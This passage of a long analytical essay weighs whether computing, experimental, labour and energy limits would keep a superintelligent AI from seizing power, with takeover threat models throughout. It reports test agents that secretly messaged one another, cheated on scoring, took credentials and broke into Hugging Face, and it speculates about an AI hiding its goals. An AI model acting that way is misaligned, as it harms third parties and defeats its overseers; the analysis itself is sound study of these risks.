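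The other replies depend more on the setting. Against the fourth premise, Gwern says that small advantages decide contests. A horse wins by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company that cut its costs by 1% or 2% could beat rivals whose profit margins are only a few per cent. This is true where the winner takes most of the prize, but many activities aren't contests. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of forks, which are perhaps 95% as good as forks can be, so a brilliant designer could add very little. Even in contests, the other side can improve too. She imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with the results much as before. (Her guess is still that there is a lot of room above human performance in general.)

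Gains can also compound, which is Gwern's answer to the fifth premise. But a small edge compounds slowly. Someone who grows 1% faster than a rival each year takes about 70 years to double their relative size, and the rival may notice well before then. Gwern's answer works best for an AI that gains quickly and can keep its gains.

Finally, a skilled AI can be copied. A human Go champion takes more than 15 years to train, whereas anyone with the program AlphaZero can copy it to another computer. The writer Holden Karnofsky builds on this in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He asks readers to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as we are, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about AIs in that position even if none of them is smarter than a person. The data centre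 could hold such a population, but at ten million or fewer it would be far smaller than humanity. Identical copies would probably also share blind spots, which makes them less useful than the same number of different people.

Gwern says that any one of his objections, if true, destroys the argument from complexity theory. One true objection would defeat it as a proof, but an AI's influence could still turn out to be small for other reasons. He concludes that anyone who wants to show that computing resources limit an AI would need a much more detailed analysis, from algorithms to tasks to economic and military outcomes.

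### What a rating gap buys

Chess is one of the few fields where people can measure skill precisely enough to do part of that analysis. If one player's Elo rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, with Komodo, a chess program rated 3358 in 2016. The gap is 476 points, so Komodo's expected score is 0.94.

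Suppose that this means a 94% chance of winning each game. The chance p of winning a game then gives a chance of winning at least three games out of five of

p^5 + 5p^4(1 − p) + 10p^3(1 − p)^2

which is about 99.8% for p = 0.94. Carlsen would win one match in 500. The calculation is slightly unfair to Komodo, since part of the missing 6% would be draws. If Komodo won 88% of games and drew the other 12%, its expected score would be the same and Carlsen would never win a match at all.

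With enough repetition, even a slight edge makes overall victory nearly certain. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game wins 59% of five-game matches, 84% of 101-game matches and 99.9% of 1,001-game matches.

Many plans, however, succeed only if every step does. Suppose an AI succeeds at each step 94% of the time and a person succeeds 90% of the time. The AI completes a 20-step plan 29% of the time, compared with 12% for the person. With 50 steps, it's 4.5% against 0.5%. The AI's relative advantage grows from a factor of 2.4 to almost 9, but it nearly always fails at the longer plan. Its prospects therefore depend on whether it can try again after a failure. An AI that tries to break a cipher can fail a thousand times in private, but if it tries to recruit an accomplice who then reports it, it may not get another chance.

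### Playing without a knight

Chess can also show how much material skill can replace, because a strong player can start with a piece missing. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon, rated around 2500, won a match 5–1 against the program Komodo, which started without a knight. With all its pieces, Komodo would have been about 900 points stronger than Smerdon. A 5–1 score corresponds to a 280-point lead for him, so the missing knight weakened Komodo by something like 1,200 points, more than twice the gap between Komodo and Carlsen. Six games are too few for an accurate figure, and programs and people get their ratings from separate pools of opponents, but the loss of one piece out of sixteen still seems to have outweighed an enormous difference in skill.

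Komodo chose its moves as if Smerdon would reply well, which is a poor way to play when behind. The volunteers who develop another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained versions to play a knight, a rook or a queen down. These versions avoid exchanging pieces and steer towards positions where people tend to make mistakes. By 2025 they were regularly beating masters in fast games despite starting without a knight. They do worse when the opponent has more time to think, and a grandmaster with an extra queen and an hour on the clock should still win.

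The amount of material that skill can replace in chess varies. It rose when programmers taught the machine to exploit human mistakes, and it falls when people have time to avoid them. It also has a limit, because a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone. An AI that can send messages is in a somewhat better position, because it can try to acquire the resources it lacks.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from chess. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, he argues that better algorithms and more computing always help in chess because the rules are simple and both players can see the whole position. By late 2023 the best program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3545 against Magnus Carlsen's 2839, which gives it an expected score of 0.98 against him. Lee argues that there need not be such a large gap in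 running an organisation or fighting a war, where nobody has complete information and the consequences of an action are hard to predict.

### What computing can't predict

Some of those consequences are impossible to work out, even for a perfect reasoner. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles in every interval d, starts at δ and makes the forecast useless when it reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

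t = d × log₂(Δ/δ).

Errors in forecasting a chaotic system grow exponentially, by the same formula as the spread of a computer worm, but here the growth works against the AI. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten doubling times (the time it takes the error to double), and measuring it a million times more accurately extends it by about twenty. Detailed weather forecasts are worse than the historical average after about ten days, and Grace expects that AI probably couldn't forecast much further ahead. More computing helps even less than better measurement, because it can't recover information that nobody collected.

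Parts of the brain behave chaotically too, so a superintelligence may be unable to predict exactly what a given person will do next month. That would make precise, long-term manipulation harder but would hardly prevent manipulation, because averages are often predictable even when single events are not. A fraudster who emails a million people doesn't know which of them will answer but can estimate fairly well how many will.

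People also deal with unpredictable systems by steering them. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be after ten bounces, so they catch it on a flipper and start again from a position they understand. Gwern cites a maxim, usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict whatever is stable and control whatever is unstable. Chaos makes steering easier in one respect, since a small push can have a large effect later.

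This is a good reply in general, but steering a system without predicting it requires continual access to it. The pinball player has to keep watching the ball and touching the flippers. A small push leads where one wants only if one knows the system's current state and dynamics very accurately, or can come back and correct the result. Other people may also be pushing back. Von Neumann's maxim comes from a lecture on the weather given around 1950, and nobody controls the weather yet.

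Another way to avoid prediction is to choose plans that need little of it. Someone crossing a river can use a bridge instead of studying the currents. An AI that wanted to cause damage might also be able to choose robust plans, and its task would be easier than building something that works. One reader of Lee's essays pointed out that disabling a vehicle is much simpler than navigating traffic.

### Questions that need an experiment

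Even where the world is perfectly regular, an AI may lack the data to work out the rules. Suppose hospital records show that patients who take a certain drug die more often. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. Bayes' rule says that the records D change the odds between two hypotheses like this:

P(H₁|D)/P(H₂|D) = P(D|H₁)/P(D|H₂) × P(H₁)/P(H₂)

If both hypotheses predict the records equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change, however much computing the AI does. The AI might find other records that do distinguish the hypotheses, and a clever AI would find them more often than we do. But sometimes someone has to run a trial, giving the drug to one randomly chosen group and withholding it from another.

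Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that an AI would need real data before it could usefully simulate an experiment. The self-driving car company Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 billion simulated miles, about 25,000 human lifetimes of driving. Its cars still had trouble with police officers directing traffic, partly because simulating an officer accurately means simulating a brain. A Chinese general who wanted to simulate an invasion of Taiwan would need to know about troop morale and secret weapons, and couldn't hold practice invasions to check the model. Engineers who overlook a way for a rocket to fail will probably leave it out of their simulator too.

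In a discussion on Understanding AI, one of Lee's readers replied that engineers build new skyscrapers without watching prototypes fall down, because they have good models and plenty of past data. The reader added that a superintelligence could run some tests and still outmanoeuvre people, provided it needed few enough and did them quickly enough. Bostrom told Lee in an interview that if one molecular design depends on a quantity nobody has measured, a smarter designer can pick a different design that works whatever the quantity turns out to be, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them.

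These replies seem right about how many tests an AI would need. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. At one a day, that takes more than four years, but a designer who could narrow the list to the best 16 would finish in about two weeks. Skill reduces the number of tests but usually can't shorten each one much, as in Luuk's simulations. If each test meant burning a filament for a year, the 16 tests would take 16 years one after another, or one year with 16 sets of equipment. The AI in the data centre has no equipment of its own, so someone outside would have to run any test it needed.

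### The attack on HAWK

Some problems need no physical experiments, and on one of them a modest amount of computing recently revealed a flaw that two years of expert review had missed. The flaw was in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist attack by quantum computers. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

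Halving the strength of a key cuts the attacker's work by much more than half. Breaking a key with a strength of 128 bits takes about 2^128 steps. At 64 bits it takes 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. This gain came from a better method of attack, which two years of expert review had not found, and nobody could have matched it by buying more computers.

The result is evidence against Gwern's third premise, at least for this kind of mathematics, because halving the key strength is far more than a slight improvement. Lee expects AI to level off near the frontier of human knowledge on many tasks, but it evidently did not on this one.

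Success against HAWK does not show that skill would go as far in everything else a catastrophe might require. The model could study a complete public description of the scheme, test its ideas by calculation and fail in private as often as necessary, and no one was trying to stop it. HAWK was not yet in use, and an AI that wanted to misuse a similar discovery would have to find and gain access to a system that relied on the weakened scheme. A human expert also took part. HAWK is also a single published success, and any estimate of what the next $100,000 would buy depends heavily on how often similar attempts fail.

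For tasks of the same kind, though, the energy limit is very loose. If a server with eight GPUs rents for about $20 an hour (a rough guess), $100,000 pays for 5,000 server-hours, or about 83 servers for 60 hours. By the earlier estimate, the data centre has around 100,000 servers, enough for about 1,200 such projects at once.

### The conquistadors as a precedent

People who think intelligence could overcome a lack of physical resources often argue from history. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) is the most developed version of this argument. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Kokotajlo infers that a small group with moderate advantages in technology and cunning can take over a much larger society.

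The usual objection is that disease helped the conquistadors win. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor along with a large part of the population. In Peru, an epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed an earlier emperor and set off a war between two of his sons, which was ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers with the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean, where the locals were no more vulnerable to disease than the Portuguese were. This is a reasonable answer, but it supports a smaller claim, because Afonso took ports and trade routes from the sea and did not bring down a large empire on land.

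Cortés's local allies raise a harder objection. Tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers, many from Tlaxcala, fought alongside him, so it is misleading to say that 500 men conquered Mexico. But he won those allies partly through skilful diplomacy, a skill an AI might also have. His diplomacy worked because the Aztecs already had enemies who wanted them gone, and an AI could try to exploit rivalries between countries or companies in the same way. It is much less clear whether any group would join an AI against the rest of humanity, though a group might do so without realising it.

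The Spaniards also brought steel swords, armour, horses and guns. A reader's comment on Understanding AI argues that this settles the matter, since Europeans weren't inherently smarter than Native Americans and without their equipment would have needed decades to make guns. An entire civilisation had produced those weapons over centuries. The conquerors arrived with physical assets that the AI in the data centre lacks.

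Cortés and Pizarro are famous because they won, so anyone who looked only at successes like theirs would greatly overestimate the odds of success. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar advantages, and four of them survived.

The analogy still shows that a large population with a functioning state can lose to a few newcomers who have better weapons and find allies, so numbers alone are no protection. But it provides very little evidence about what a newcomer can achieve by thinking alone, because none of the conquerors had to rely on thought alone.

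### The case that power comes from elsewhere

Katja Grace makes the more general sceptical argument that people are powerful mainly because of the societies they belong to. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. Within one society, intelligence makes only a modest difference. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and remarks that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Even with John von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years.

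This is a good argument against fearing a single machine that is somewhat smarter than a person. It is less reassuring about the data centre, which could hold more minds than the Manhattan Project employed. Grace says that only an entity on the scale of a society should expect society-level achievements, and she guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. But they may not get what she calls affordances, such as the right to own property, hold a job or give orders. The Manhattan Project also depended on physical resources, including factories and uranium.

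Lee applies the argument to knowledge. A physics student who has reached the frontier of the subject by reading 20 textbooks won't become superhuman by reading 200. Much valuable knowledge isn't in textbooks but scattered among millions of people and private databases, an idea Lee borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it to explain why central planners fail. Computing power can be moved from one task to another, but knowledge of French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Lee therefore expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and armies to have the best AI for weapons. Armies wouldn't want to share what they know with a rogue machine, so power would stay spread out.

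In the comments on Understanding AI, Lee responded to a reader who raised Karnofsky's scenario by granting the AI a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, then asking what it would do next. He pointed out that a killer-robot factory needs a building permit, that officials would want to meet the chief executive, and that the workers would notice what they were making. Building on a remote island would first require a port. He argued that small secret workshops could produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war. Lee admits that a superintelligence might think of something he can't. He also accepts that we would be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything and it then turned against us, so he wants to keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure.

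*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Lee and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, about how soon AI could maintain itself without human labour. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the work relies on knowledge nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial motive to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently general AI could relearn it by trial and error. She thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself within ten years, while Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%.

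They disagree much less about a weaker milestone, an AI running a society that still depends on human labour. Lee thinks this could in theory happen a decade or more before robots could replace people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI told them. He doubts that people would put up with it, but that doubt is about human behaviour, and it leaves permanent loss of control possible long before machines can do without us.

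Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the argument its most general form. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them as saying that "intelligence" is a slippery concept which people should split into capability and power. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish writes that those who fear superintelligence assume more capable AI will inevitably become more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think this depends on institutions, incentives and regulation. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that their view doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. Unlike an argument about energy or chips, theirs could be right even if the physical ceiling is extremely high.

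Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already near the limit in some fields. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and events could prove either prediction wrong. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution on the savannah never selected for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he misunderstood them, because by human ability they mean what people can do with their tools, including AI.

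That is a strong reply if defenders do have comparable tools, but it applies less to a contest between an unusually capable AI and an office that hasn't updated its software. The prediction about persuasion also leaves out the easier case of persuading people to do things that really are in their interests. Sotala's corporate adviser, for example, gains power by giving good advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits on AI's power are outside it "and should be", which mixes a description with a recommendation. An institution can refuse to give an AI authority over its bank accounts or its power station, and while it refuses, the AI's intelligence may give it little power. But the institution can change its mind when a competitor gains an advantage by granting that authority. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that their framework will hold forever, and they say they don't know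 what comes after the period they describe.

### What a building full of thinkers could do

How far the AI in the one-gigawatt data centre could substitute skill for resources varies enormously by task. Finding flaws in published software or mathematics requires almost nothing except thought, so its computing would be most useful for large-scale digital destruction, though it would still have to get an attack out of the building. Developing a new pathogen requires laboratory tests. The AI could reduce their number but couldn't carry out any of them itself, and each would give somebody a chance to notice. Using existing weapons requires access to them, which extra computing doesn't directly supply.

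Permanent loss of control is the hardest case to judge, because the resource the AI lacks is people's trust, which it can earn by being useful.

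## Checking whether the system will stay within its starting resources

If an AI earns people's trust, they could give it more computers, electricity and money as well as influence. The one-gigawatt limit assumed in every estimate so far would then no longer hold.

Limits of nature, such as the speed of light and the Landauer limit on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, hold whatever anyone does. Other limits depend on present circumstances and hold only while certain contracts, machines, budgets or rules stay as they are. The data centre's one gigawatt is a limit of this second kind, because its owner could pay for another power line.

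The safety argument needed the ceiling C to lie below the harm threshold H. If the ceiling depends on circumstances, the argument needs

C(t) < H(t) for every future date t,

because both can move. Suppose the threshold stays put and the ceiling doubles every d years from a starting value C₀. The ceiling then reaches the threshold after

t = d × log₂(H/C₀).

If a system's resource limit starts at a hundredth of what a catastrophe would require, fewer than seven doublings would raise it to that level. That could take seven years or seventy, depending on how easily the supply of electricity, chips and money can grow.

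### A threshold for expansion

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how capable an agent must be before its starting resources stop mattering. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to one chapter of the book, explains his answer using a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, careful about risks to its existence, internally coordinated and without opponents. A set of abilities passes Bostrom's threshold if a wise singleton with those abilities could eventually take over much of the accessible universe.

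Bostrom thinks human-level intelligence would be enough for a system to expand beyond its starting resources, and that a few narrow skills might be too. This seems plausible, since humanity started with stone tools and reached nuclear power without any outside supplier. A shortage of resources would only delay a system with these abilities.

But this conclusion depends mostly on the condition that the agent has no opponents. The AI in the data centre has an owner who can switch it off and a grid operator who can refuse it more power, and it may have rivals. It may also be unable to wait, if its developer plans to replace it next year. One member of the reading group worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close its electronic stock markets and make people sign for their shares in person rather than let that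 happen. Institutions could react, though perhaps not that quickly.

To expand against opposition, an AI would need far greater abilities. It would need what Bostrom calls superpowers, abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that intelligence automatically brings such power. Our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, he says, with no comparable gain in power. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to mice, with a much bigger brain but no control over them.

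So it matters a great deal whether people would oppose an AI's expansion or help with it.

### Access that people hand over

At present they mostly help. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 and OpenAI announced Dots three weeks later, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026). Both are personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user and keep working after the user closes the app. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, using any accounts the user gives them access to.

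Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says that more than 10 million people have used Muse, according to a *Fortune* headline.

Dots also show how quickly a limit of circumstances can move. They use a lot of computing, and OpenAI at first offered them to individuals only with a $100-a-month subscription. On 2 December it extended them to $20-a-month subscribers and to Europe. Forlini reports that OpenAI credits the expansion to more efficient models, one of which costs about a seventh as much as its predecessor on harder everyday tasks. The shortage of computing eased within about two months, largely because of better software.

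OpenAI and Meta have both put limits on their agents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, Muse asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, though by default it asks about only some actions. Other companies can also refuse to deal with the agents, and Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site.

The spread of these agents suggests that large numbers of people will give an AI access to their accounts within months, just because it is convenient. It is not evidence that any AI has used this access to gain power. Each agent works for its own user, who can disconnect it, so having 10 million users does not give one AI control of 10 million people's money. But many of these agents run on the same few models, so a serious fault in one model could appear in many accounts at once.

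### Capacity that people build

People also build more capacity because they expect to benefit from it. Live Science imagines a superintelligence asking us to build huge server farms, make as many advanced chips as possible and dig up rare earth minerals, then points out that people are already doing all this. Luisa Rodriguez describes a stronger motive: whoever first builds an economy of robots run by superintelligence would gain unprecedented economic and military advantages. If governments believe that, each has a reason to expand before its rivals do, even if the AI wants nothing.

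Money can still run short. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise its latest $20 billion, according to press reports that Forlini cites. Investors who lose confidence could halt expansion for years, but they could regain it just as easily, so their doubts are a poor safeguard.

How much money would the AI in the data centre need to outgrow its building? At the earlier rough price of $20 an hour for a server with eight GPUs, renting another 100,000 servers for a year would cost

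100,000 × 8,760 hours × $20 ≈ $17.5 billion.

The AI could hardly hide spending on that scale, but an owner who believed in the project could afford it, since it is less than half of what OpenAI expects to burn this year. A million dollars would rent about six servers for a year. That would add almost nothing to the AI's total computing power, but it might be enough to run one copy outside the building, where cutting the building's power wouldn't stop it.

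### Access that AI agents took

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the fullest independent account, draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

OpenAI had given each agent a hacking exercise and meant to keep the agents apart. Many of the exercises had no permitted solution. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and used it to work out how to cheat. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

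Most of the agents wanted to learn how the test would score them. METR used an AI model to sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 66 as interested in obtaining credentials or infrastructure for shared use. These counts are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels closely.

The incident shows that AI agents will sometimes take resources that nobody gave them, even for a goal as ordinary as a good test score. The agents in this case gathered passwords, internet access and the use of a stranger's rented computer because these might help with almost any way of cheating. Theorists call this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that agents with very different goals tend to find the same resources useful.

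It also shows how poorly a barrier can work. Agents in an earlier round of tests had misused the same internal system so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the system on 6 July and approved new tests on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were communicating again.

There is much less evidence here of a drive to survive or grow. The motives METR counted include neither. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin or end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. A few held back for ethical reasons. One refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

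The test was also unusual because it was about hacking, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its public model from hacking. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, so the report does not answer that question.

Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. (OpenAI says agents kept breaking into its own systems after that date.) Owners usually try to end stolen access as soon as they notice it, so an AI trying to grow steadily would probably do better with access that people gave it willingly.

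### The need for human workers

An AI needs people to keep its resources running, however it gets them. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, because people run the power plants and make and install replacement parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world.

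This would soon affect the data centre. If its 800,000 GPUs last six years on average, it needs more than 300 replacements every day.

This is a serious objection to the idea that an AI would directly cause extinction. It's strongest against an AI with long-term goals, which would need to survive to pursue them. It's weaker against an AI that doesn't care about its future, or a person using an AI as a weapon. AI Impacts concedes that people sometimes kill others and then themselves. The objection also doesn't rule out mass death that leaves enough workers alive, or a permanent loss of human control in which people go on working for the AI.

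There are several replies, and each requires something different of the AI.

**The AI could wait** until machines were able to replace human workers, and do nothing hostile before then. It would have to keep its goals, and keep them hidden, for that whole time. AI Impacts adds that a sensible AI would want to test every skill in the supply chain before relying on it, and that people would notice an AI learning to make chips or run a power grid. That would make it hard to prepare in secret, but the tests may not have to be secret. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as fast as they can, because it will be quicker and cheaper. The AI would then test its skills openly, in work that the companies' customers pay for.

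**It could keep some people working.** Cotra thinks AIs might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people, or might take control while still depending on human labour. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots would need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks they would need closer to tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. For example, a mine in Chile might need a person for only 1% of its work, but that person would have to be in Chile.

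AI Impacts argues that persuading everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than persuading a chosen few. That is true if people have to support the AI knowingly, but most workers need only a wage and an ordinary reason to turn up. Copper miners, for example, don't usually ask who will use the copper.

**It could use robots.** Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but they aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good enough brains, which better AI would supply. Lee thinks the main problem is their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an egg without breaking it, and a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week isn't worth having. Once a good prototype exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million or a billion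 cheap and reliable robots. His example of a slow rollout is delivery robots, which he has reported on. The ones he saw at an American university six years ago worked well, but they still aren't everywhere.

**It could run on less hardware.** An AI that ran only 1% of the data centre's GPUs and kept the others as spares would have enough for about 600 years, if stored chips lasted that long. It would need only around 10 megawatts, which a solar farm could provide, and would still have up to 8,000 brain-equivalents. On these figures, repairs look like a tighter constraint than the supply of chips. Robots would have to swap the chips, mend the cooling and clean the solar panels, and they would wear out too. The AI would survive only if it rebuilt an industrial economy before its last robots failed.

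Even if these replies are correct, the dependence still exists today. But it results from circumstances that can change, and the people trying hardest to remove it are doing so for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Robots that build robots

Some people think this limit could disappear very suddenly. They expect an *industrial explosion*, in which robots build factories that build more robots, much as AI might design better AI. At first, AI would direct human workers, perhaps through their phones, and bring ordinary workers and firms closer to the standard of the best. Supporters of the idea guess this might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then gradually take over the work, including making more robots. Much later, the machines might be built at microscopic size, since small things reproduce faster.

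One way to estimate the speed is to calculate how long today's factories would take to produce new factories worth as much as themselves. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to nearly half the worth of its buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. If AI got two to four times as much out of the same equipment, the doubling time would be a year or less. Another method compares the cost of a humanoid robot with the wages of the worker it could replace, and also gives about a year after some corrections. Both methods are crude because they rely on prices, and a biscuit factory can't simply switch to making robot arms of the same value.

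Growth might then speed up, because industries usually get cheaper as they produce more. The supporters expect robots to double in number between one and five times before the doubling time halves. If the first doubling takes d years and the doubling time halves after every n doublings, the total time for any number of doublings is less than

nd + nd/2 + nd/4 + … = 2nd.

This is finite-time blow-up again, so something must eventually stop it. A rat population doubles in about six weeks in good conditions, which is a rough guide to how fast complicated things can copy themselves. The table shows how long a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings, would take if the first doubling took a year.

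| Doublings before the doubling time halves | Time with no minimum | Time with a six-week minimum |
|---|---|---|
| It never halves | 30 years | 30 years |
| 5 | About 10 years | About 10.5 years |
| 3 | About 6 years | About 8 years |
| 1 | About 2 years | About 5 years |

A billionfold increase would take the world from about 100,000 humanoid robots to 10^14. If each used 100 watts, as a human body does, together they would use about 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

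### The rest of the supply chain

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made the most direct objection in Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024). She was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted computing clusters of 100 gigawatts by 2030 and self-replicating robot factories spreading across Nevada. Hossenfelder asked what the robots would build the factories from. If other robots mine and transport the materials, somebody has to build those robots too. She argued that scaling up an advanced product requires scaling up every component that goes into it.

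If each robot needs fixed amounts a₁, a₂, … of various inputs, and x₁, x₂, … are the amounts available each year, the number of robots that anyone can make in a year is the smallest of

x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, and so on.

In the long run, the number of robots can therefore grow only as fast as the supply of the slowest-growing essential input. If the supply of all the other parts doubled every year but the supply of one kind of motor took five years to double, the 30 doublings would take 150 years.

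Shortages already slow AI down. In her debate with Lee, Cotra says AI companies are straining the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. In the United States, new power plants often wait years to connect to the grid. Hossenfelder notes that the physics laboratory CERN spent $20 million and several years just planning its next particle collider.

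People who expect an industrial explosion answer that shortages have never permanently capped economic growth. When something runs short, people use less of it, find more of it or replace it with something else. A superintelligence should be able to find substitutes faster than we do, but it would still have to build and test them.

Hossenfelder's objection seems right about the near future, and it counts heavily against growth tables like the one above, which treat all of industry as a single robot. But it doesn't establish a permanent ceiling, and she expects the robot revolution to arrive eventually, after decades at best. An AI would also need far less than a billionfold increase to do without people. Lee's lower figure, 100 million robots, is ten doublings from 100,000. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or 50 years at the pace of the slow motor.

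### Heat and land at the energy ceiling

If growth got past every other bottleneck on Earth, the planet's energy supply would still limit it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this supply is about 3,000 times present use, not counting solar energy captured in space. Earth might not remain livable if machines used that much.

People now use about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms, so 3,000 times as much is 6 × 10^16 watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Machines at the ceiling would therefore take about half the sunlight that now warms the planet and feeds its plants.

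The table gives rough figures for several levels of energy use. The land column assumes that an average of 185 watts of sunlight reaches each square metre of ground, and that solar panels with no gaps between them turn a quarter of it into electricity. The last column applies if the energy comes from a source other than sunlight reaching the Earth, such as nuclear fusion.

| Energy use compared with today | Share of absorbed sunlight | Land covered by solar panels | Heat added by other sources (watts per square metre) |
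|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.2% | 3% | 0.4 |
| 60 times | 1% | 17% | 2.4 |
| 500 times | 8% | One and a half times all land | 20 |
| 3,000 times | 50% | Nearly nine times all land | 120 |

Today's solar panels could not supply enough energy to reach the ceiling even if they covered the oceans as well as the land. Much better panels would still have to capture most of the sunlight that hits the Earth's surface. Food would run out long before that, because crops need the same light. At 60 times present energy use, the panels would already cover more land than all the world's cropland does now.

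Fusion or fission would need much less land, but nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. Machines that released 1% as much heat would add 2.4 watts per square metre, about three-fifths of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. By the usual estimates of how the climate responds, this would eventually make the planet about 2 °C warmer, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases. Humanity could survive that, though many people would suffer.

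They could not live with 120 watts. The planet would have to radiate half as much heat again as it does now, and radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. Seen from space, the Earth has a temperature of about 255 kelvin, which would rise by a factor of

1.5^(1/4) ≈ 1.11,

or about 27 °C. If the surface warmed by the same amount, its average temperature would go from 15 °C to above 40 °C. The real figure would probably be higher, because warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

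So the energy ceiling may be too high to protect us, because conditions could become unlivable for people well before an AI reached it. An AI that kept building towards the ceiling could cause human extinction as a side effect, without attacking anyone. This would happen only if people lost the power to stop the building or chose not to use it. The AI might also stop early for its own reasons, since computers work less efficiently in the heat and it could move its factories into space.

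If a fusion-powered AI started at one gigawatt and kept doubling its power use, it would add 2.4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface after about 20 doublings and reach the ceiling after about 26. The Earth would become too hot for people at some point during the last six doublings.

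## Deciding whether a deliberate cap would protect

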